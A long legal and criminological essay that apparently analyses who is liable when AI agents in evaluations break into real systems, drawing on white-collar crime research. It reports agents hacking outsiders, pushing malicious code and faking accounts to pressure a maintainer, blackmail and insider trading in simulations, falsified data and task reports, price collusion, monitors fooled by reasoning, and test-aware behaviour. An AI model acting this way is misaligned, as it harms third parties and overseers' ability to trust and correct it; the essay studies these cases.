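The evidence about the agents is strong. LASST quotes a report by METR, a non-profit that studies AI models, which found that some agents recognised in their reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". A human hacker who left such notes would find it very hard to deny knowledge. But the rules for deciding what a company knows start from what its people know, so LASST needs the court either to extend those rules to software or to find that a human had the knowledge.

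A federal appeals court had considered a related question eight weeks earlier. Amazon wanted to stop Perplexity, an AI company, from letting an assistant in its browser shop on Amazon's site for customers. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against Perplexity. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports. The court applied this reasoning to both the federal and California statutes. Techdirt's summary was that a person does the accessing, and the challenge is to work out which person.

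The decision appears to help LASST, but it may not apply to this case. OpenAI set the agents' task itself, so it had no customer to point to, and California's statute covers anyone who knowingly causes access as well as anyone who gains it. But Perplexity's users wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's agents to visit Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit also limited its ruling to the facts before it, and a California state court need not follow a federal court's reading of a California statute.

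That leaves OpenAI's employees, some of whom had seen the escapes in May. Others let the evaluation continue after the June alert, which came a day after agents had, by LASST's account, taken administrator control of the internal software store. Those facts show that employees knew about escapes, but not that anyone knew the agents were in Hugging Face's servers or was practically certain they would get there.

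Under the usual federal test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. LASST could point to the monitoring software that OpenAI used elsewhere but not on these evaluations. But it would also have to show that somebody left the monitor off to avoid finding out, and the public record suggests an oversight or haste at least as strongly. The staff who handled the June alert looked into it but misunderstood what they saw. On these facts, recklessness seems easier to argue than knowledge, but section 502 does not use the word "recklessly". Internal messages could change that assessment if the case reaches the stage where LASST can demand them.

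Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an escape can say it did not know its agents could behave that way. Four non-profits make a similar argument in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which they filed against five AI companies on 12 November with Whitmer among the lawyers. They quote the companies' own warnings about AI and allege that the companies know their systems do not reliably behave as intended.

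But knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it will. A builder who puts up enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die on one of them, but no court would say that he knowingly killed the worker. The argument that a developer knew becomes stronger as escapes become more frequent. If half of its tests ended in a break-in, its managers could hardly claim that they didn't expect the next one.

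### What section 1714.46 removes

LASST addresses the lack of a human who intended the intrusion by relying on section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

In a California civil case, section 1714.46 bars a developer from arguing that its AI agent's own decision caused the harm. Defendants can sometimes make a similar argument about a person. If a builder carelessly leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it and steals the silver, the builder may say that the burglar's free and deliberate choice caused the loss. Courts sometimes accept that another person's decision breaks the chain of causation. Without the section, OpenAI might try to argue that it left a gap in a sandbox,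 but that the agents decided for themselves to go through it and attack a stranger.

Under the section, the builder is liable for the silver only if the owner proves that leaving the ladder was careless. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can still blame other people. In a negligence suit, OpenAI could argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have expected the attack. Under section 502, LASST must prove knowledge, so when OpenAI replies that nobody knew, it is denying part of LASST's case and doesn't need to mention autonomy.

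LASST argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm and "is thus responsible". That conclusion doesn't follow, because the section removes a defence but doesn't establish the knowledge that the computer crime law requires. LASST might reply that "nobody here knew" amounts to "the AI did it", and that the legislature cannot have meant to allow that excuse again. A judge could have some sympathy with this argument, but accepting it would mean reading a rule about defences as a change to the definition of a crime.

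Another, smaller difficulty is that the section refers to harm to the plaintiff, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. LASST would have to persuade the court that its diverted hours are a harm the AI caused.

### What officials have done

Public authorities have pursued OpenAI while these questions remain unanswered. Alabama's attorney general opened an inquiry and subpoenaed the company, according to headlines collected on PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI, over possible harm to consumers.

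California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation and says it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

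Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which is the language of negligence. He can show deception by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did, and nuisance from the danger to the public, without proving that anyone meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. As a public prosecutor, he also doesn't have to show a loss of his own, so his case avoids two of LASST's main problems. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

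The White House had asked for tougher use of the federal hacking law even before the intrusion. In an executive order of 2 June, the president told the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. But an executive order cannot change what prosecutors must prove to establish the crime.

### Three ways to close the gap

Under the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose, the May sightings and the June alert would be evidence of unreasonable conduct, and a claimant would not need to show that any employee expected an attack on Hugging Face. If the hacking statutes used this standard in civil cases, a victim could also recover its clean-up costs.

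A court could not adopt it under the present statutes, however, because the legislature wrote "knowingly" and "intentionally" into them. In both laws, those words apply to victims' claims for money as well as to criminal prosecutions. Legislators would have to amend the civil provisions separately to let victims sue over careless testing without also making it a hacking offence.

Gervais and Nay would instead look for intent in the system's conduct, using a list of factors. In the intrusion, agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small compartment of the system to controlling machines across several clusters. This would be very hard to do by accident, and a court that judged by conduct could easily call it intentional.

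Attributing the agents' intent to OpenAI is harder. If the company automatically answered for whatever its agents seemed to intend, a careful developer and a careless one would both count as intentional hackers. The test could also err in the developer's favour. Anthropic admitted in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In some of those tests, it had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An agent that believed its target was simulated arguably did not intend to break into a real company. The developer would then benefit from its own mistake in misinforming the agent.

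A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would extend the federal hacking law to "AI agent operators", Mills reported. OpenAI ran the agents that entered Hugging Face, so it would be a natural defendant in a similar case. Prosecutors could not use the bill for the July intrusion, because the US Constitution forbids punishing people under a law passed after the event. Bailey doubts that Congress should amend the hacking law, since such laws are supposed to apply in the same way whatever technology the defendant used.

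The effect of any such amendment would depend on the mental state it required of the operator. If prosecutors still had to prove intentional access, changing how the law describes the defendant would not help them, because they would still lack proof of intent. If they had to prove no mental state at all, they could convict a company of hacking after an escape that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A middle course would be to require recklessness about the access itself. The decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June could then be enough for a charge, if the people who made it had understood the risk to outsiders.

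## What research on white-collar offenders found about harm without hostility

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wished Hugging Face any harm. People who do serious damage through their work often wish no one harm, and criminologists have studied them since 1939, when the American sociologist Edwin Sutherland gave white-collar crime its name. He defined it as crime by "a person of respectability and high social status" in the course of his occupation. Directors who agree with their rivals to raise prices, for example, want profit. They have nothing against the customers who pay more and would be just as happy to get the money elsewhere.

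White-collar crime is the best-studied case of people doing serious harm to victims they bear no ill will. Researchers have traced some of its causes to offenders' feelings, such as guilt, and the excuses they make to ease it. Other causes lie in how organisations set targets, check work and pass on information, and these could affect an AI agent whether or not it feels anything.

### Sutherland's seventy corporations

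For *White Collar Crime* (1949), Sutherland went through the legal records of the 70 largest industrial and mercantile companies in the United States, covering each company's lifetime, which averaged about 45 years. He counted 980 decisions that a company had broken the law on matters such as competition, labour relations and fraud. That was an average of 14 per company, and 97 per cent of the companies had at least two. *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (Simpson, 2019) reports that criminal courts made only 158 of the decisions. Most of the rest came from civil courts and administrative commissions.

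Sutherland had already defended this way of counting. In an earlier tally, *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?* (Sutherland, 1945) classed 473 of 547 decisions as findings of crime, although only 9 per cent of the 547 came from criminal courts. He argued that an act is a crime if the law describes it as socially injurious and provides a penalty for it, even if nobody imposes the penalty. He also thought that officials chose the gentler procedure for defendants they respected. Criminal prosecutions made up 71 per cent of the antitrust actions that the US Justice Department won against trade unions between 1890 and 1929, compared with 27 per cent of those it won against businesses.

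The legal scholar Paul Tappan objected that only a criminal court, applying criminal standards of proof and intent, can establish that someone is a criminal. In a passage quoted in *White-Collar Crime* (Newman, 1958), he argued that looser definitions would let a sociologist attach the label to anyone "he conceives nefarious". Newman points out that many regulatory laws require no proof of intent, so a food manufacturer could break one through an honest mistake. Sutherland answered that many states also punished bigamy and passing bad cheques without proof of criminal intent. He doubted that honest mistakes were common, since a firm that advertises gumwood furniture as mahogany seldom does so by accident.

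Tappan's objection is sound if the question is what the companies intended. A decision that required no proof of intent cannot show whether the violation was deliberate, reckless or accidental, so the 980 decisions measure how often large companies broke the law but reveal little about why. Newer figures have the same weakness. Simpson reports 10,812 federal cases brought against large American companies between the mid-1990s and the mid-2010s, of which under 5 per cent were criminal. For environmental and competition offences, the figure was about half of one per cent. To learn about motives, researchers had to talk to offenders or read what they had written at the time.

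### What offenders tell themselves

Donald Cressey, who began his research under Sutherland, talked to prisoners in Illinois, Indiana and California who had abused a position of financial trust, and he drew on these studies in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*. In his account, an embezzler first has a money problem that he feels unable to share with anyone. He then sees that he could solve it secretly by misusing his position. Finally, he finds a way to describe the theft that lets him go on thinking of himself as trustworthy, such as telling himself that he is only borrowing the money.

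Klenowski and Copes (2013) tested Cressey's theory again in *Looking Back at Other People's Money* and found strong evidence that offenders' rationalisations made the crimes possible. Secret money problems seemed to matter much less than they had to the prisoners Cressey had studied.

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, had meanwhile sorted these excuses into five types. Their subject was juvenile delinquents, but criminologists have since applied the list widely to fraud and embezzlement. Sykes and Matza thought that most delinquents accept society's rules and feel guilty about breaking them, and so need some way to neutralise the guilt in advance:

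1. Denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it"). The offender blames an accident, bad companions or something else beyond his control.
2. Denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody"). A car thief says he borrowed the car, or a vandal says the owner can afford the repair.
3. Denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them"). The offender treats the harm as a deserved punishment.
4. Condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me"). He changes the subject to the faults of the police, teachers or other critics.
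5. Appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself"). He puts the claims of his friends or his gang above the law.

The first technique, denial of responsibility, stretches the law's distinction between intended and unintended harm. Sykes and Matza illustrate that distinction with Holmes's remark that even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked. The businessmen Sutherland studied used some of the same techniques. They called government investigators "snoopers" and said that every seller exaggerates. One food manufacturer hired a chemist to check its advertisements, and his manager told him to stop calling claims "dishonest" and write instead that making them "would not be good policy".

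The weak point in this research is that Sykes and Matza's theory requires the excuse to come before the act, but researchers usually hear it afterwards, from people with good reason to present themselves well. Sykes and Matza called the evidence available at the time scattered and fragmentary.

They also mentioned briefly that a victim who is absent, unknown or "a vague abstraction" may hardly enter the offender's mind. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School later made this central to his explanation of corporate crime in *Why They Do It* (2016). According to Parloff's *A Harvard Professor Studied Infamous White-Collar Criminals. Here's What He Learned* (2016), Soltes spent seven years in contact with nearly 50 convicted executives, mostly by phone, email and letter. He found that they "never even stopped to consider" that they would harm real people, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Why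 They Do It*. They were solving an immediate business problem, and the people their solution would harm were far away.

According to ProMarket, Soltes calls this a failure of intuition rather than reasoning. Most people would immediately feel that taking a stranger's wallet was wrong. An executive who changes a figure in the accounts may cost thousands of shareholders more in total, but he doesn't see them, and each may lose only a little. Sutherland had noticed this in 1945, when he wrote that the effects of a white-collar crime may be spread over many years and perhaps millions of people.

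*Coping with Fraud Offending Over Time* (2020) drew on 42 interviews with people who had committed serious fraud. They often struggled with guilt, shame and fear of detection, and developed ways of coping so they could carry on. This may not contradict Soltes, because an executive can fail to think about victims when a fraud begins and still feel guilty later. The former finance chiefs in *Boiling the Frog Slowly* (2018), all convicted of major accounting frauds, described sliding into them gradually.

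### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had warned the evening before that the cold might damage its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case because it looked like ordinary misconduct under commercial pressure, with "amoral, calculating managers", as she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

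Vaughan changed her mind after working through an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she concludes that the managers broke no rules and that the Challenger disaster was a mistake. Her evidence is better than most in this field because the documents date from before the accident, so nobody wrote them to excuse it.

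The mistake developed over years. The boosters often came back from a flight with damage their designers had not predicted. Each time, engineers treated the damage as an increased risk, looked for a local cause, fixed it and ran tests, and then classed the boosters as an "acceptable risk" again. Several flights might follow without trouble. When new damage appeared, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted, so the amount of damage they would accept kept growing. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Money and deadlines influenced these judgments, since NASA had promised Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself by flying often, but nobody consciously chose to put the schedule ahead of the astronauts' lives.

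What Vaughan calls structural secrecy kept people elsewhere at NASA from stepping in. In a large organisation, the division of work keeps people from knowing what others know, even if nobody hides anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers depended on summaries from the engineers whose judgment they were supposed to check.

The same thing happened on a small scale during the telephone conference on the eve of the launch, which joined 34 people at three sites. The contractor's engineers recommended against launching. NASA's managers found errors in the engineers' hastily prepared charts and challenged them harshly. The contractor's team then left the line to confer, and its managers came back and recommended launching. With no video link, people at the other two sites couldn't tell that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites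 had been expecting a cancellation. After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers used figures that had been available that night to plot temperature against booster damage for every earlier launch, and the connection was plain.

Knowledge of the agents' message board was split in much the same way among OpenAI's staff before the July intrusion.

### Whether punishment deters companies

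Lawmakers who rely on punishment usually assume that managers weigh the likely penalty against the likely gain. Vaughan reviewed the evidence for this and found little. Only two of 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. Another study followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found that imprisonment had not made them less likely to offend again. Simpson adds that the authorities discover few corporate crimes, and that an overconfident manager may accept the risk of a later penalty in return for a certain reward now.

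The broadest test is *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of measures against corporate crime. New laws and punitive sanctions had no significant deterrent effect when used alone. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, deterred companies, but not in every type of study. Only combinations of measures had consistent results, reducing offending by both companies and individuals.

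These results are less reliable than they look. The evaluation body 3ie has low confidence in the review by Schell-Busey and colleagues, although it gives a high rating to a longer review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) praises the team's diligence but finds limits in most of the tests. *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018) later used the reviewers' own data to show that pooling studies is problematic when researchers disagree about what counts as corporate crime.

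The findings still matter for liability because Learned Hand's formula will make a company safer only if somebody there weighs the risk. NASA's engineers had already classed the risk as acceptable, so a larger penalty for losing a shuttle might have changed nothing. Outside inspectors could have asked for the temperature chart. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to hire such inspectors itself, but first it has to suspect that it is missing something.

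### What could carry over to a machine

The psychological half of this research deals with guilt, shame and rationalisation. A technique of neutralisation works by relieving guilt, so it can't explain the behaviour of a system that feels none. Some of what the agents wrote during the July intrusion, such as "arguably unauthorized", resembles the excuses on Sykes and Matza's list. The resemblance is weak evidence about what caused the break-in, because a model trained on human writing could produce such sentences without feeling anything.

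The structural causes need only something that chooses its actions by their results.

| Cause | Evidence from people | Possible counterpart in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Companies rewarded advertising agencies for higher sales and cared little about their methods (Sutherland) | A grader scores the answer and ignores how the agent got it |
| Pressure | Violations rise with competition and economic strain (Vaughan) | The agent must complete tasks it cannot solve by permitted means |
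| Distance | Executives did not think about remote victims (Soltes) | Damage to an outsider does not lower the agent's score |
| Weak monitoring | Authorities discover few corporate crimes (Simpson) | Nobody checks the agent's reasoning or its network traffic |
| Split knowledge | Engineers' objections did not reach the other sites (Vaughan) | Several agents share a task, and each member of staff sees only part of it |

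Sutherland's point about advertising comes closest to the Hugging Face case. He wrote that companies seldom told their advertising agencies to lie, but rewarded those that sold more. OpenAI's grader likewise rewarded results regardless of how they were achieved. Experiments on AI agents, and on people who delegate work to them, have tested this kind of arrangement more directly.

Distance from victims is less relevant to AI agents. An executive who met the shareholders he was about to ruin might lose his nerve out of sympathy. There is no reason to expect the same of an agent whose score ignores the victim, because the victim's distance would make no difference to the score. To prevent the harm, the developer would have to make it count in training or block the action, rather than rely on bringing victims closer.

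### Offenders who know exactly whom they hurt

Many white-collar offenders think about what they are doing. Sutherland concluded that a substantial part of corporate lawbreaking was deliberate and organised, and that the corporation came closer to "pure reason" than any person. He thought companies chose crimes that were hard to prove and victims who were unlikely to fight back. He quoted the nineteenth-century financier Daniel Drew, who regretted making a good profit at Cornelius Vanderbilt's expense because Vanderbilt, unlike scattered outsiders, was powerful enough to retaliate.

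Vaughan accepts that such cases exist. Executives who fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment said they had known it was illegal and harmful. Managers at Ford weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against a monetary value for the lives the change would save, and kept producing the car after people had died. Embezzlers also generally know whose money they are taking.

These cases are strong evidence against distance as a general explanation. They also cast some doubt on Soltes's interviews, since a convicted executive would rather say he never thought about the victims than say he thought about them and went ahead. But they are not cases of hostility. Drew wanted money and chose the safest people to take it from, much as the man who wanted a sea view chose the tree that blocked it.

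The objection changes which people are the better comparison for AI cases. An agent that called its own plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" and carried on resembles the price-fixers more than the executives who never thought about their victims, at least in what it wrote. OpenAI's staff, who saw separate pieces of the problem and kept the tests running, are more like the engineers on the Challenger call.

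## AI agents that broke rules to reach a target

The shuttle engineers and many of the convicted executives caused harm while under pressure to meet a target. Since 2023 researchers have tested whether AI agents do the same. Most of their evidence comes from simulations, but in 2026 they could also study agents that had broken into real systems.

### Simulated offices

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a stock trader at a struggling firm. A manager demanded better results, the model failed to find good trades, and a colleague then passed on a tip about a merger that was not yet public. GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It usually gave the manager a different reason for the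 trade. When the researchers eased the pressure, it used the tip less often.

Researchers have since tested newer models than GPT-4 with the same design, in which the easiest way to reach a goal is forbidden. In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used it to test 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model handled a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. The blackmail almost disappeared in a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the company's plans and the model's assigned goal. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" (quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions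 of AI?*, 2026) and said it knew of no such case in real use.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents for more ordinary misconduct than blackmail, which few businesses need to worry about. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a job, a set of rules and a performance target that conflicts with the rules. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify and another 25 just miss the cut-off on a laboratory test. Without any hostility towards the patients, MiniMax's M2.7 model treated the 25 results as probable data entry errors, though it had no evidence for this, and overwrote them.

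The current version of the benchmark covers 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules, while GPT-5.5 broke them in 21 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 63 per cent. Each scenario came in two forms, one with an order to reach the target and one that only made clear how much depended on it. Across all models, agents broke the rules in about 34 per cent of scenarios with the order and 29 per cent without it, so most of the misconduct did not depend on anyone insisting. Because every version contained a target, the benchmark can't show how often the agents would have cheated without one, as the controls in the two earlier studies could.

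Small changes of setting affected misconduct more than the order did. Agents manipulated experimental data in 67 per cent of runs when preparing it for a journal submission, but in under 5 per cent when doing nearly the same job for a grant renewal. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors. The rate fell in five of nine product lines and rose in four. Only two of the changes clearly exceeded chance, and both were rises, including one from 6 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 21 per cent for GPT-5.5. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own misconduct, the models classified between 61 and 96 per cent of it as wrong.

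In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave up this kind of control for realism. They ran six agents for two weeks, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with email accounts, persistent memory and broad permissions on their own machines. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them fail. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and reported unfinished tasks as complete. One agent disabled its email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The study had no comparison condition and reported no failure rates, so it shows only that such failures can happen. Most of them also look more like mistakes than harm done to reach a goal, and the agents seldom pursued anything for long without new instructions.

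### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of secret data belonging to a fictional target and was wrongly told that it had no internet access.

Two of the models could no longer reach their targets. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to give up eight times, but the command for stopping didn't work. It then broke into a stranger's machine. An unreleased research model lost its target when a timer in the exercise shut down the target machine, and it went on to attack neighbouring systems. When Anthropic replayed that moment and offered the model a way to stop without penalty, the model always took the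 offer.

The other two incidents differ in what the models wrote about their targets. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, then downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic replayed the decision with and without small changes. The model acted against the company in 69 per cent of unaltered replays and in 67 per cent of those where it saw further proof that the company was real. When a notice said that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23 per cent, and most of those actions were harmless browsing. With a firm note from the operator, it fell to zero.

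Claude Mythos 5 maintained that nothing outside its test was real. It published malicious code in a public software library, 15 outside systems installed the code, and the model entered a security company's database using information leaked from one of them. It wrote that a sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", but rejected the idea one step later. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they classed 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1 per cent of its steps.

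In replays from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

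Mythos 5's reasoning also misled the software meant to catch such behaviour. An Anthropic monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it had only the actions. A court deciding whether a developer monitored its agents with reasonable care might therefore have to consider how the monitoring worked, as well as whether it was switched on.

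### The replays of a real attack

A similar incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was testing models' hacking skills and had deliberately allowed open internet access and turned off some safety filters. Across 122 attempts at two challenges, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

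AISI (2026) said that no real-world harm resulted. If the maintainer had suffered a loss, they would have had to decide whether to blame the public body that ran the test or the company that built the model. Cyber Daily reported that the institute had set the challenges up wrongly, with no apparent solution, and believed this had pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack for AISI inside a simulator. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the code, then edited the summary of earlier work that long-running agents use as memory, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack was out of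 bounds and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every observed replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section whose heading told the model not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement stopped the model. Placement may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while AISI put its facts in a summary of past work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came last, and in 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns after it. So telling an agent the rules at the start may be a weak precaution if it then works for 30 hours.

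Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fake. It cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which is common among programmers, and sometimes the 2026 date, which was correct. Every faulty argument the researchers found favoured carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, could not find a single cause.

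Other models behaved better, at least in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges, and Anthropic built a similar exercise.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: took at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
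| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38 per cent of runs. This result supports the suspicion that OpenAI's training had strengthened the tendencies behind the July intrusion, although it comes from one experiment on another company's model.

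### People who leave the cheating to a machine

A person usually sets the agent's target, and may prefer not to know how the agent reaches it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this preference in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*), which reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the die rolls they saw and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

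About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three quarters were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. Other participants only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get false reports without lying themselves or spelling out a lie for the machine. No more than 16 per cent of this group chose honesty.

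In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in plain language for either a person or a language model. They did not always ask the model to cheat more, but the model was much more likely than a person to carry out a fully dishonest request. Warnings built into the system reduced this compliance, especially when they prohibited the specific kind of cheating. The stakes were small and nobody's job was at risk, so the percentages may not carry over to a company. The finding is still useful to a claimant because it shows why a vague instruction is poor evidence of innocent intent.

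### Prices that nobody agreed

The same could happen when an ordinary business tells its pricing software to maximise profit. The software may find that competing less earns more, and customers then pay higher prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, the level at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. They also learned to punish a rival that undercut them and then return to the high price.

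In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on GPT-4 each set prices for one seller over 300 rounds. The agents were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival. Prices settled above the competitive level, and a few innocuous-looking words in the instructions affected how far above. Prices were lower when the agents were told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents often wrote in their plans about avoiding a price war. Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, rationalised joining a price-fixing scheme in a business simulation, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical.

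American competition law would be hard to apply to the GPT-4 agents. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits a "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade, so a claimant has to prove an agreement. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and keep prices high break no law if each decides alone, even though drivers pay as much as they would under a secret deal.

The litigation over RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows how sharing data through software can count as evidence of an agreement between competitors. Tenants sued the company and many large landlords, and the US Justice Department brought its own case in August 2024. Both alleged that landlords had fed private data on their rents into software that used it to advise their competitors. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the tenants' main case continue. He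 found an agreement plausible because each landlord had handed over its data knowing that its competitors were doing the same. The defendants denied wrongdoing, but landlords later agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage's software would stop using competitors' recent private data.

Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar case, *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025). The Ninth Circuit held that hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software, where the software did not pool their confidential information. In the tenants' case, the evidence of agreement was what people had done before the software recommended anything. There would be no such evidence if two sellers' separate agents learned to keep prices high, and proving that both sellers were careless would not show that they had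 agreed.

### How contrived are the tests?

The usual objection to these experiments is that their designers gave the model a chance to misbehave, removed the honest alternatives and then reported that it misbehaved. Li and colleagues deliberately left loopholes in their scenarios and warn that their rates do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real use. Anthropic says much the same of its own replications, in which an automated auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. The table above supports these warnings, since Opus 5 misbehaved in 1 per cent of AISI's runs and 31 per cent of Anthropic's. The rates differ partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and partly because small details of a test greatly affect the results.

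Models may also notice that they are being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 made threats in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it said it was a test. The hacking tests could err in either direction. A model may attack more readily if it thinks its victims are fake, and GPT-6 Astra said in 89 per cent of AISI's runs that its results were fabricated. But a model may also behave better than usual if it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer Claude models had improved or had become better at spotting such tests.

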